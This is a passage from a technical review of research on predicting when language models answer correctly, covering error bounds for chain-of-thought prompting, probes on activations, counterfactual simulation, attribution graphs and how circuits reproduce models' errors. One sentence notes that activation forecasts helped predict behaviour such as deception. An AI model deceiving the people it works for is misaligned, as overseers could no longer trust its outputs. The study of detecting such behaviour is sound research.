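The unequal training fits the theory in one respect, since the bound implies that chains work when the model has mastered their steps. But even without the bound, we would expect a model to do better on steps it has practised. A fairer experiment would train a second copy of the model on the steps of the poor decomposition, with the same number of examples, and test both copies with both prompts. Training would explain the result if each copy did best with its own decomposition, while the decomposition itself would matter if both copies did better with the good one.

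In another experiment, the researchers mixed passages of Shakespeare into the training data for addition. Accuracy with a chain fell only slightly, even when half of the data was Shakespeare. They conclude that models can ignore irrelevant steps in a chain. But the irrelevant text was in the training data, and the chains at test time were relevant. GPT-4's 2.5 per cent on city equations is more direct evidence, and it counts against their conclusion.

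### Why a bound can rank prompts without forecasting a score

An upper bound limits how large an error can be, but the actual error may be far smaller. Suppose two prompts have bounds of 0.3 and 0.6. If each actual error is about a third of its bound, the bounds rank the prompts correctly, even though neither accurately predicts the size of the error. If the actual errors are 0.2 and 0.1, the ranking is wrong as well. Ranking prompts by their bounds is therefore a reasonable guess when the prompts are similar, but it needs checking.

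Hu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the error of majority voting, where the model writes several chains and gives the most common answer. This bound can be far above the actual error. Suppose the demonstrations have identified the task, only two answers are possible, and each chain is right with a probability of 60 per cent. With 101 chains, the vote is wrong about 2 per cent of the time. The bound on that probability is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound does correctly imply that more chains are better.

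The formal theorems in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* are even weaker than their informal versions. The final bound for a single answer includes an extra term of at least 2.5, even if the model is perfect on all its training prompts. If the loss is a difference between two probabilities, it can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out no possible value. The result for reasoning chains uses the version of the bound without this term.

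The exponential penalty also comes from the method of proof. By definition, $L$ limits how fast the loss can rise between a training prompt and the test prompt, so the loss can rise by at most $L$ times the distance between them. This penalty is linear and always smaller than the one in the formal theorem for a single answer. An unclear step may still raise the loss substantially, but there is no reason to expect the increase to be exponential.

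The formal bound for chains is also a problem for forecasting because its right-hand side includes the quantity a forecaster is trying to predict, which is the difference between the model's final answer and the answer an ideal model would reach by an ideal chain.

Calculating a value for the informal bound would require $L_k$ for each step of a real prompt. The paper's closest measurement is how strongly Qwen3-235B's output responds to the instruction symbols in three-digit additions, with 1 to 50 demonstrations. With plus signs throughout, the response stayed near zero. When the researchers replaced every plus sign with a multiplication sign but kept the sums as answers, the response started high and declined as the demonstrations revealed the real operation. When the wrong symbol varied between demonstrations, the response increased as demonstrations were added.

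These results fit the paper's separate theorem that the influence of instructions should fade exponentially as consistent demonstrations accumulate. They don't give $L_k$, because they concern the symbols in the prompt rather than the steps of a chain. They also measure the slope only at single prompts, while $L_k$ depends on the steepest slope along a whole path to the training data.

The other models have the same difficulty, because nobody can count the training tasks per unknown for a commercial language model or list the rival tasks that determine $\lambda$. A forecaster could instead estimate the constants from behaviour, as Arora and colleagues did with their priors. If the error is 0.40 with two worked demonstrations and 0.20 with four, the Bayesian formula suggests 0.05 with eight, provided that the pretraining error is negligible. Someone can check this forecast, but making it requires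 measurements on the same task, and a few short prompts won't show where the error levels off.

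## Predicting right and wrong answers from a model's internals

A forecaster who can't calculate the constants in these theories can still look at the model's activations. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model's answer to a prompt is right by checking whether the model still uses the mechanism behind its earlier right answers. They focused mainly on out-of-distribution prompts, which differ from the ones they used to find the mechanism.

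### Finding where a model stores a variable

The clearest example is the indirect-object task, in which the model has to complete a text such as "Ana and Ben were working at the station. Ben decided to give a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, "Ana". According to earlier research, models solve this task by working out the answer's position, that is, whether it is the first or the second of the two names. A quantity like this, which the model computes on the way to its answer, is called a causal variable.

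Huang and colleagues located the variable with a method called distributed alignment search:

1. Take two prompts that the model answers correctly. In the prompt above, the answer is the first name. In "Carl and Dora were working at the shop. Carl decided to give a book to", it is the second.
2. Choose some directions in the residual stream. Replace the Ana prompt's values along those directions with the values from the Dora prompt.
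3. Look at the new answer. If the directions carry the position, the answer should change from "Ana" to "Ben", the second name in the same prompt. If it changes to "Dora", the directions carry the name itself.
4. Adjust the directions and repeat this with many pairs of prompts, until the swap produces the expected answer as often as possible.

This is activation patching on part of a vector. If $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, the patched activation is

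$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - P)\,r_{\text{Ana}} + P\,r_{\text{Dora}}$$

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the search used 10,000 pairs. It found the position in 256 directions at the second mention of the repeated name, in layers 9 to 12.

### Checking whether a new prompt uses the same variable

Suppose the names are now those of Chinese poets, written in Chinese characters. The model's accuracy on such prompts fell from 98 to 83 per cent. To predict which answers are right, Huang and colleagues use counterfactual simulation:

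1. Run the model on the new prompt and note the position of the name it gives, say the first.
2. Save the new prompt's activation along the located directions.
3. Insert it into several old prompts that the model answered correctly, including the one about Carl and Dora.
4. Count how often the model now gives the name in the expected position. For the old prompt about Carl and Dora, that would be "Carl".

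If this works in nine of ten old prompts, the score is 0.9, and the answer to the new prompt is probably right. A low score suggests that the model reached its answer some other way. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers, but it can only check an answer the model has already given, and it requires an extra run for every old prompt.

It also misses errors in which the model computes the wrong position but represents it clearly. The old prompts will then all change in line with the wrong answer, and the score will be high.

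Value probing takes less compute because it requires no patching after the search. The researchers train a simple classifier to read the variable's value, "first" or "second", from the located directions, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. On a new prompt, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value, so an activation that lies between "first" and "second" gets a low score. The classifier can give this score before the model answers.

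### Ten changes to the prompts

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks. One was the indirect-object task. In the others, the model had to decide whether a price lies between two others (PriceTag), name the country a city is in (RAVEL), answer the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, and follow an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. They made two kinds of changes to each task's prompts, such as adding typing errors or rephrasing the question.

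They scored each predictor by its AUC-ROC, the chance that it ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The main baseline was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. With Chinese names it scored 0.997, while the best confidence measure scored 0.767.

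One of the ten changes was to the demonstrations. The original RAVEL prompt contained one demonstration, a city and its country, followed by the query city. The changed prompt had two demonstrations, both about cities in Suriname, and the query city was always outside Suriname.

| Predictor, with demonstrations from Suriname | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.931 |
| Probe on the located variable | 0.917 |
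| Ordinary probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.858 |
| Best confidence score | 0.739 |
| Value probing | 0.652 |

Both probes in the table are classifiers trained on examples of right and wrong answers, so the difference between them comes from which part of the model they read. The probe on the located variable almost matched counterfactual simulation, and it can predict whether an answer will be right before the model gives it.

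A likely reason for the confidence score's poor result is that two demonstrations ending in "Suriname" can lead the model to repeat the word, much as an induction head would, so it could give a wrong answer with high confidence. Counterfactual simulation would detect the error because the activation at the query city would still encode, for example, France, and inserting it into old prompts would produce "France" instead of "Suriname".

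Suriname was an extreme case, however. The appendix gives results for seven countries:

| Country in both demonstrations | Model's accuracy, per cent | Best confidence score | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89 | 0.933 | 0.932 |
| China | 88 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87 | 0.911 | 0.929 |
| India | 85 | 0.911 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82 | 0.898 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78 | 0.792 | 0.934 |
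| Suriname | 72 | 0.739 | 0.931 |

(The main results give the accuracy for Suriname as 78 per cent.) Confidence worked about as well as counterfactual simulation when the demonstrations did little harm, but much worse when they often misled the model. The advantage of counterfactual simulation is therefore its stability, which is useful because a forecaster doesn't know beforehand whether a new set of demonstrations will be like Vietnam or like Suriname.

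### Where confidence did as well or better

On ordinary MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. When Huang and colleagues added a false option, "The correct answer is A", counterfactual simulation scored higher, at 0.810 compared with 0.770 for confidence. They conclude that causal methods don't outperform confidence on MMLU. The only variable they could locate was the position of the chosen option, since questions on law and algebra have little else in common, and a model can represent "option C" clearly even after making a mistake in the algebra.

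Confidence also won clearly on one of the Harry Potter changes, by 0.931 to 0.860, when the passages in the prompt were longer.

A variable can also affect the answer without reliably predicting errors. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Someone also has to propose the variable first. For a word problem about Ana's pens, this would mean knowing which intermediate results the model computes and where.

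### Probes that read the prompt before a chain begins

When a model writes a chain of thought, predicting whether its answer will be right is most useful before the first token. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, trained small neural networks on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the chain would lead to a right answer. As a baseline, they trained BERT, an older language model often used to classify text, on the prompt's text alone. Half of the answers in each test set were right, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

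| Correct predictions, per cent | Llama 3.1 8B: activations | Llama 3.1 8B: text only | Mistral 7B: activations | Mistral 7B: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 64.7 | 60.1 |
| Olympiad problems | 76.4 | 69.1 | 71.8 | 68.8 |
| Chinese school exercises | 69.1 | 66.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 |

Predictions from the activations were always better, but only by 1.6 to 7.3 points. For the Olympiad problems, most of what could be predicted could be predicted from their wording alone.

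Reading further into the chain didn't always improve the predictions. For Llama, prediction accuracy on AQuA rose from 60.0 per cent before the chain to 69.4 per cent at its end, but on the Olympiad problems it stayed at about 76 per cent. For Mistral on AQuA, it rose to 80.2 per cent, and the text-only baseline rose to 71.8 per cent. One reason is that Mistral's failed chains often contained a statement that none of the options was correct, which a text classifier can also detect.

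*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) kept the prompts the same and varied how long the model reasoned. It used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with three levels of reasoning effort, and compared a linear probe with two text-only baselines. One baseline used the question's length, and the other, TF-IDF, used its words, weighting rare ones more heavily.

| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy, per cent | Probe, AUC-ROC | Words, AUC-ROC | Length, AUC-ROC |
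|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

More reasoning made the model more accurate and its remaining errors harder to predict. This is plausible because more can happen in a longer chain of thought that the model's state before the first token doesn't determine.

The exact figures are uncertain, though, because each is an average over three datasets, one of which is the 2025 AIME, with only 30 problems. At high effort the model got 93.3 per cent of those right, so the probe's score on that dataset depends on how it ranked just two errors. A more flexible probe scored 0.76 at high effort, which may reflect the same noise. Results on nearly 3,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions are better evidence for the trend. On those problems, the correlation between predicted and actual success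 rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.40 at high effort.

The text-only baselines sometimes outperformed the linear probe. For greedy answers by Qwen2.5-1.5B, a baseline using question length scored 0.73 and the probe scored 0.68. For a distilled DeepSeek model on programming problems, a baseline using the words of the question scored 0.83 and the probe scored 0.81.

Lugoloobi and colleagues were still able to use the probes to choose one of five model settings for each MATH problem, weighing the predicted chance of success against the cost. This matched the accuracy of the best setting at about 70 per cent lower cost.

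### Transfer from trivia to arithmetic

*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe built from trivia questions transfers to other datasets. They averaged a model's activations over trivia questions it would answer correctly and subtracted the average over those it would get wrong. They then used the resulting direction to score questions from the other datasets, and compared it with a classifier that used a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. Afzal and colleagues trained and tested each probe on the same dataset, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test transfer between domains such as mathematics and code.

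| AUC-ROC for Llama 3.3 70B, after training on trivia | Activations | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Other trivia questions | 0.826 | 0.759 |
| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 |
| Olympic medals | 0.770 | 0.568 |
| Simple sums | 0.835 | 0.449 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 |

For the other five models, the text-only classifier was better on trivia, but its performance dropped much more when the questions changed. The direction in the activations must therefore contain information about the model's knowledge that isn't in the wording.

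This predictive success did not carry over to GSM8K, where the six models' scores ranged from 0.499 to 0.601, and more training data made no difference. Directions trained on GSM8K itself did predict success there, so the activations contain the information, but in a different direction. A probe can therefore seem reliable after tests on cities, medals and simple sums and still be useless on word problems.

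The prompts in this study contained three demonstrations. The researchers say the choice of demonstrations had no significant effect on performance, but they did not test the probe with misleading ones like those from Suriname.

### Why a probe can predict without explaining

A probe may succeed by detecting that a question is hard. This is useful for prediction, but it doesn't show how the model processes the question or what would change the outcome.

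In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on activations from the first few tokens of a chain of thought. After four tokens, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC-ROC of 0.84, while a baseline that used chain length and next-token uncertainty reached at most 0.59. David concludes that the model assesses its own chance of success very early.

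However, half of the problems were easy and half were hard, and Qwen3-8B solved 85.1 per cent of the easy ones and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. These figures imply that a predictor given only the difficulty labels would score about 0.77, which makes it a much stronger baseline than the one in the paper. Within the two groups, the probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, so the labels don't account for everything it picked up.

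The probe may also be partly predicting which solutions are long. David stopped every output after 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 chains reached that limit. The model's accuracy implies about 620 wrong answers, so many of these may be unfinished chains.

Several papers use stricter comparisons. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats, by more than the noise, a classifier based on features of the prompt such as topic and length. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that activations alone predicted correctness with an AUC-ROC of 0.683, while question features combined with the model's token probabilities reached 0.681. Adding activations to that baseline raised the AUC-ROC by about 0.05. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning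 Failures* (2026), two probes meant to find where a reasoning chain goes wrong did worse than a simple length-based rule in all 20 runs, even though one probe's training data included about two-thirds of the test cases.

One model's activations can also predict a lot about another model's answer. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained networks to forecast a model's average activation over its whole answer from its activations on the prompt. The forecasts stayed accurate on new kinds of prompt and helped to predict behaviour such as deception, though the paper doesn't use them to predict correctness. Activations from Qwen2.5 forecast the answer activations of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 almost as well as those models' own activations did. Much of the forecast must therefore depend on what the prompt is about, which any competent model represents.

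Huang and colleagues found that a probe trained on parts of the activation outside the located variable did worse when the prompts changed. It scored 0.737 on ordinary indirect-object prompts but 0.541 on prompts with Chinese names. Those parts correlated with right answers on the original prompts but had little to do with producing them.

### Graphs of a single reasoning step

The probes above predict the final answer. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, tried to detect individual wrong steps in chains by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the computation behind each step:

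1. Train a substitute for every feed-forward layer, called a transcoder. It imitates the layer's output but builds it from a small number of active features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "multiplication".
2. Run the model with these substitutes in place.
3. Starting from the scores for the next token, trace the strongest influences back through the features to the input tokens. The result is an attribution graph, in which each link shows how strongly one feature or token affects another.
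4. Keep the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence, for example 80 per cent.
5. Summarise the graph in numbers, such as how many features are active in each layer, how strong they are and how densely they are connected.
6. Train a classifier on these numbers to separate right steps from wrong ones.

The researchers call this circuit-based reasoning verification, though the graphs don't identify the kind of circuit that earlier work found for chains of thought. They tested it on logical expressions with "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions and GSM8K.

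| | Graph classifier, AUC-ROC | Best other method, AUC-ROC | Right steps wrongly flagged when the graph classifier catches 95 per cent of wrong steps, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37 |
| GSM8K | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80 |

The graphs beat confidence scores and ordinary probes on every task. But the classifier raises many false alarms, which is a serious problem when errors are rare. Only 0.2 per cent of the logic steps were wrong. In 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 19 of the 20 errors but also flag about 7,900 correct steps. None of the rival methods used only the text of a step, so it's unclear how much better the graphs are than a baseline that uses, for example, the step's length or the operation it performs.

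The classifier mostly failed to carry over to other tasks:

| AUC-ROC | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Trained on arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Trained on GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Trained on all three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

The scores were close to guessing even for transfer between arithmetic expressions and arithmetic word problems. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error, but only if its training data includes them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph.

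The researchers also used the graphs to correct mistakes. Given the expression 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly worked out that 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph showed an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature. These interventions explain more than a probe does because they identify a feature that changes the outcome. Two successful cases don't show how often such corrections would work, or how often they would spoil a correct step.

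### A test with demonstrations and reasoning together

None of these experiments varied demonstrations and reasoning together. Huang and colleagues varied the demonstrations, but the model named the country directly. Lugoloobi and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning but not the demonstrations. Afzal and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both studied chains of thought from prompts without demonstrations.

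A suitable test could extend the task about cities. The model would have to name the capital of the country in which a city lies, so that the country becomes an intermediate step that the model can either write down or leave unwritten. There would be six kinds of prompt, with no demonstrations, demonstrations from various countries or demonstrations from Suriname, each with a forced direct answer or with reasoning. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

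1. Locate the country variable using direct answers and demonstrations from various countries.
2. For each new city and each kind of prompt, read the variable before the model writes anything. Use it to predict the probability of a right answer, and record all the predictions.
3. Run the prompts. For those with reasoning, apply counterfactual simulation at the point where the model writes the country.
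4. Compare the predictions with those of a text-only classifier, which should also receive the demonstrations, and with the rule that adds the separate gains.

The third step would show how the demonstrations from Suriname cause errors. The model might represent France internally but write "Suriname", in which case reasoning would turn a temporary bias into a written error. It might instead write "France" and then give the right capital, in which case reasoning would prevent the error.

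The predicted probabilities have to match the actual accuracy for every kind of prompt, and AUC-ROC alone doesn't test this. In the invented example with four prompts at the start, a predictor could rank the questions perfectly within each prompt, for an AUC-ROC of 1, while giving all four prompts the same average probability of success. It would then forecast an interaction of zero, but the interaction was −13 points.

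The most informative questions would be those that a model gets right only with demonstrations or only without them, as LLaMA 3.1 8B did with some questions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A predictor that only detects difficulty gives a question the same score in both cases, so it can't distinguish questions that demonstrations helped the model answer from those they caused it to get wrong.

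## Testing whether an explanation reproduces a model's errors

A circuit can have nearly the same accuracy as the whole model and still get different questions wrong. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the model's behaviour when they ablate everything outside it. They tend to report average faithfulness over many prompts, most of which a capable model answers correctly.

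Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at right and wrong answers separately. Their main example is again the indirect-object task, where the right answer to a prompt such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" is "Sara". They compared GPT-2 small's choice between the two names with the choices of four circuits, one worked out by hand in earlier research and three found by automated methods. To test each circuit, they replaced the attention heads or connections outside it with average values.

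| Circuit | Same answer when the model is right, per cent | Same answer when the model is wrong, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 99.5 | 15.2 |
| ACDC | 97.3 | 11.8 |
| EAP-IG | 99.1 | 41.7 |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3 | 11.4 |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that doesn't repeat the model's mistake gives the correct answer. All of these circuits matched fewer of the model's errors than a coin flip would, which is about half. The automated methods searched for circuits that match the model's output probabilities, whether the model was right or wrong, so rewarding correct answers doesn't explain the gap.

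### How an average hides the gap

GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 test prompts. Applying the manual circuit's rates to all of them gives these approximate counts, alongside those for a rule that always picks the correct name:

| | Matches among 99,116 right answers | Matches among 884 errors | Overall agreement, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual circuit | 98,620 | 134 | 98.8 |
| Always the correct name | 99,116 | 0 | 99.1 |

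The rule contains no information about the model, yet it agrees with the model more often than the circuit does.

Comparing accuracies would be just as misleading. The circuit's accuracy is 99.4 per cent, close to the model's 99.1. But the model also makes only 134 of the circuit's roughly 630 errors, so a forecaster who relied on the circuit would miss 750 of the model's 884 errors.

### Rare errors and close calls

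On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1 per cent of Gemma-2 2B's connections matched 80.3 per cent of the model's right answers and 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. A gap like this could arise if the examples used to find the circuit contained few errors, because the search might then drop the parts that produce them. But the model got 38.4 per cent of those examples wrong, so a shortage of errors is unlikely to be the whole cause here.

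Zhang and colleagues also tried giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on the name task. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on right answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. With 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, the reweighting would gain about 245 matches on errors and lose about 7,600 on right answers.

Models also tend to prefer their wrong answers only weakly, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. The researchers therefore compared errors with right answers that the model preferred equally weakly. The manual circuit still matched 94.9 per cent of these right answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap between the two rates shrank from 57 to 40 percentage points. For one Llama 3.1 8B circuit on ARC-Challenge, the gap reversed. That circuit matched 80.0 per cent of right answers overall but only 46.7 per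 cent of the weakly preferred ones, compared with 54.9 per cent of errors, so it had trouble with weak preferences in general.

The gap vanished without any matching in the docstring task, where a small transformer has to name the next argument of a Python function from 14 candidates and is wrong about 35 per cent of the time. An EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4 per cent of the model's errors and 65.6 per cent of its right answers. But a gap can also be small because the circuit reproduces fewer right answers. When the replacement values came from altered prompts instead of averages, the manual docstring circuit's gap fell from 41 to 8 points, mainly because its agreement on right answers fell from 77.1 to 47.2 per cent.

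### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions to the manual circuit for the name task to find out what it had left out. Each addition was an attention head at a particular position in the prompt. The search rewarded matching the model's errors and penalised losing correct answers and adding components. It selected 63 additions.

On 26,000 held-out prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, the larger circuit raised agreement with the model on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered agreement on right answers from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. It matched 137 more errors but 106 fewer right answers, so overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points. The improvement on errors is therefore barely visible in the overall average.

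Two controls suggest that these particular heads matter. Random additions of the same structure matched between 17 and 41 per cent of the errors. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same loss of right answers, matched 20 per cent.

The researchers then traced how the added heads produce the errors. In the original circuit, some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this information to stop the model from copying that name. The added heads bring in information about the object, such as the bone, which changes the signal from these suppressing heads, so the model may copy "Courtney". Patching only the changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 errors. When the researchers took the object information from a prompt with "snack" in place of the original object, 107 of the 137 answers became correct. When they held the suppressing heads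 fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of the object's influence passes through these heads.

The manual circuit was right about how the model finds the correct name, but it gave no reason to expect that changing "bone" to "snack" could change the answer. Demonstrations contain many such incidental words, and an explanation of why demonstrations help could easily omit the ones that mislead the model.

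Matching a model's errors does not prove that an explanation is correct. For Qwen2.5 on ARC-Challenge, adding a fixed correction to the score of each answer letter raised a circuit's agreement with the model from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent on errors and from 59.3 to 70.3 per cent on right answers, without changing the circuit.

### Different examples, different circuits

The circuit a search finds also depends on the examples used. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task in which a sequence of words repeats and the model has to continue it. They varied only how common the words were. In the largest model, pairs of circuits found with words of different frequencies overlapped by 36.6 per cent on average, only slightly less than the 38.5 per cent for pairs found with fresh samples of equally common words.

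The circuits nevertheless functioned similarly. Connections that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency improved accuracy at the other frequencies by 81 to 97 per cent as much as at their own. In all models except the smallest, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subnetworks that both solve the indirect-object task perfectly but overlap by only 4.1 per cent.

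Different circuits can also reflect real differences in how a model handles different versions of a task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, changed the wording, complexity or subject matter of a task and tested each circuit on the other versions. In only 43 of 136 pairs did both circuits work on each other's version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found by asking Qwen2.5-7B about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions, where 1 means it fully matches the model, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A circuit found using prompts with two demonstrations might likewise fail on prompts with eight.

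A high faithfulness score doesn't show that the model uses only one mechanism. When Rai and colleagues mixed additions with questions about boxes, the search returned a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on the first task and 0.70 on the second. Circuits found on either task alone did very badly on the other. Comparing lists of components is therefore weak evidence of whether a known explanation covers a new prompt, and the researcher has to run the circuit on that prompt to find out.

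Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, make the search itself more stable. They repeat it on many random subsets of the examples and keep only the components that nearly every search selects. These components provably stay in the circuit if someone adds, removes or replaces up to $r$ examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

Here $p$ is the chance of leaving out each example, and $\tau$ is the share of searches that must select a component. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the default for image models, the guarantee covers a single change. Raising $p$ to 0.95 would extend it to 11 changes, but each search would use only about a twentieth of the examples.

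On the ordinary indirect-object task, the certified circuit for GPT-2 small used 12.9 per cent of the model's connections and the uncertified circuit used 30.0 per cent. Both circuits answered every prompt correctly. On a harder version with unfamiliar prompts, the full model was wrong on 21 per cent of the prompts and the certified circuit on only 9 per cent, so the circuit can have reproduced at most 43 per cent of the model's errors. Anani and colleagues count the circuit's higher accuracy as an improvement. That makes sense if the goal is to isolate a skill, but not if it is to predict when the model will fail.

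### From one model to another

An explanation that is stable within one model might not apply to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that researchers first need to specify what is supposed to carry over. Components in two models could have the same function, form at the same stage of training, occupy similar layers, interact with other parts in the same way, or correspond to similar regions of the weights.

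Trott tested two of these possibilities with heads that attend to the previous token, like those in the first step of an induction circuit. He used Pythia transformers of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, and each size was trained from nine random starting points. The heads appeared at about the same time in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of training. A single curve over training time accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The heads' locations varied much more than their timing. Even among the smallest models, the heads sometimes formed in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4.

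We could therefore forecast fairly safely that a new Pythia model will develop such a head, but not which head it will be. The models were unusually similar, since they shared a design and training data, and Trott measured attention patterns without testing what the heads contribute to predictions. It is harder to forecast how a new model will use demonstrations and reasoning. For example, on GSM8K, GPT-4 depended on its written chain of thought much less than ChatGPT did.

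Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an algorithm can stay the same while the components that carry it out change. A forecaster should therefore base the prediction for a new model on the algorithm, and locate the components again before ablating them.

### Six tests for a forecast

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that none of four common families of methods, including probes and attention maps, meets all three standards. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes prediction on new examples and testing by intervention part of its definition of a mechanistic explanation. A forecast of how well a prompt will perform should pass more specific tests:

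1. **The forecaster states it before anyone runs the prompts.** Otherwise the forecaster could choose a scale or scoring rule that happens to favour the explanation. Gao and Gao could recognise that their attention formula had failed on longer prompts because they had fixed the acceptable error beforehand.
2. **It holds for new prompts and new models.** The new prompts should differ in wording, length and number of demonstrations, since a circuit can fail when only the position of the relevant item changes. At least one model should have played no part in building the explanation.
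3. **It beats simple baselines.** These include the model's confidence, a classifier that reads only the text, and the sum of the separate gains from demonstrations and reasoning. When errors are rare, another is to predict that every answer will be right, which beat the manual circuit in the count above.
4. **It is right about errors as well as successes.** The forecaster should report the two separately and predict the particular wrong answer where possible. For demonstrations, this means predicting which answers they will correct and which they will spoil, since the two can cancel out in the average.
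5. **Interventions support it.** The explanation should predict how the answer will change when an experimenter alters the proposed mechanism, as counterfactual simulation does. Finding the mechanism is not enough, because the matched-compute study of induction heads found models that had more of these heads but depended on them less.
6. **It gives the right sign and size for the interaction.** An explanation could predict the effect of demonstrations on direct answers and the effect of reasoning without demonstrations, and still be wrong about prompts that combine them.

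The fifth test needs suitable controls. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter when Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent and had a similar effect on new questions, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with their values from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city. Without the replacement control, a researcher could have mistaken them for the place where the model stores the answer.

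The interaction combines four accuracies, so it is hard to predict precisely. If the forecasts for the four prompts have independent errors of about 3 points each, the typical error in the interaction is about 6 points. It is also hard to measure. With GSM8K's 1,319 questions and accuracies like those of Kojima and colleagues, sampling alone gives the interaction a standard error of about 2.3 points if the four results are independent, though using the same questions for all four prompts usually reduces this. The interaction of +2.8 points in their data is therefore too small to be a good test of whether a forecast has the right sign. A better test would use a task where theory predicts a large interaction, such as one in which the model learns an unfamiliar order of steps from the demonstrations and needs a chain of thought to carry them out.

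### Explanations that help without passing every test

Some researchers would hold explanations to a looser standard than this. The best known are Neel Nanda and the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller tasks that stand in for the real goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, says Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

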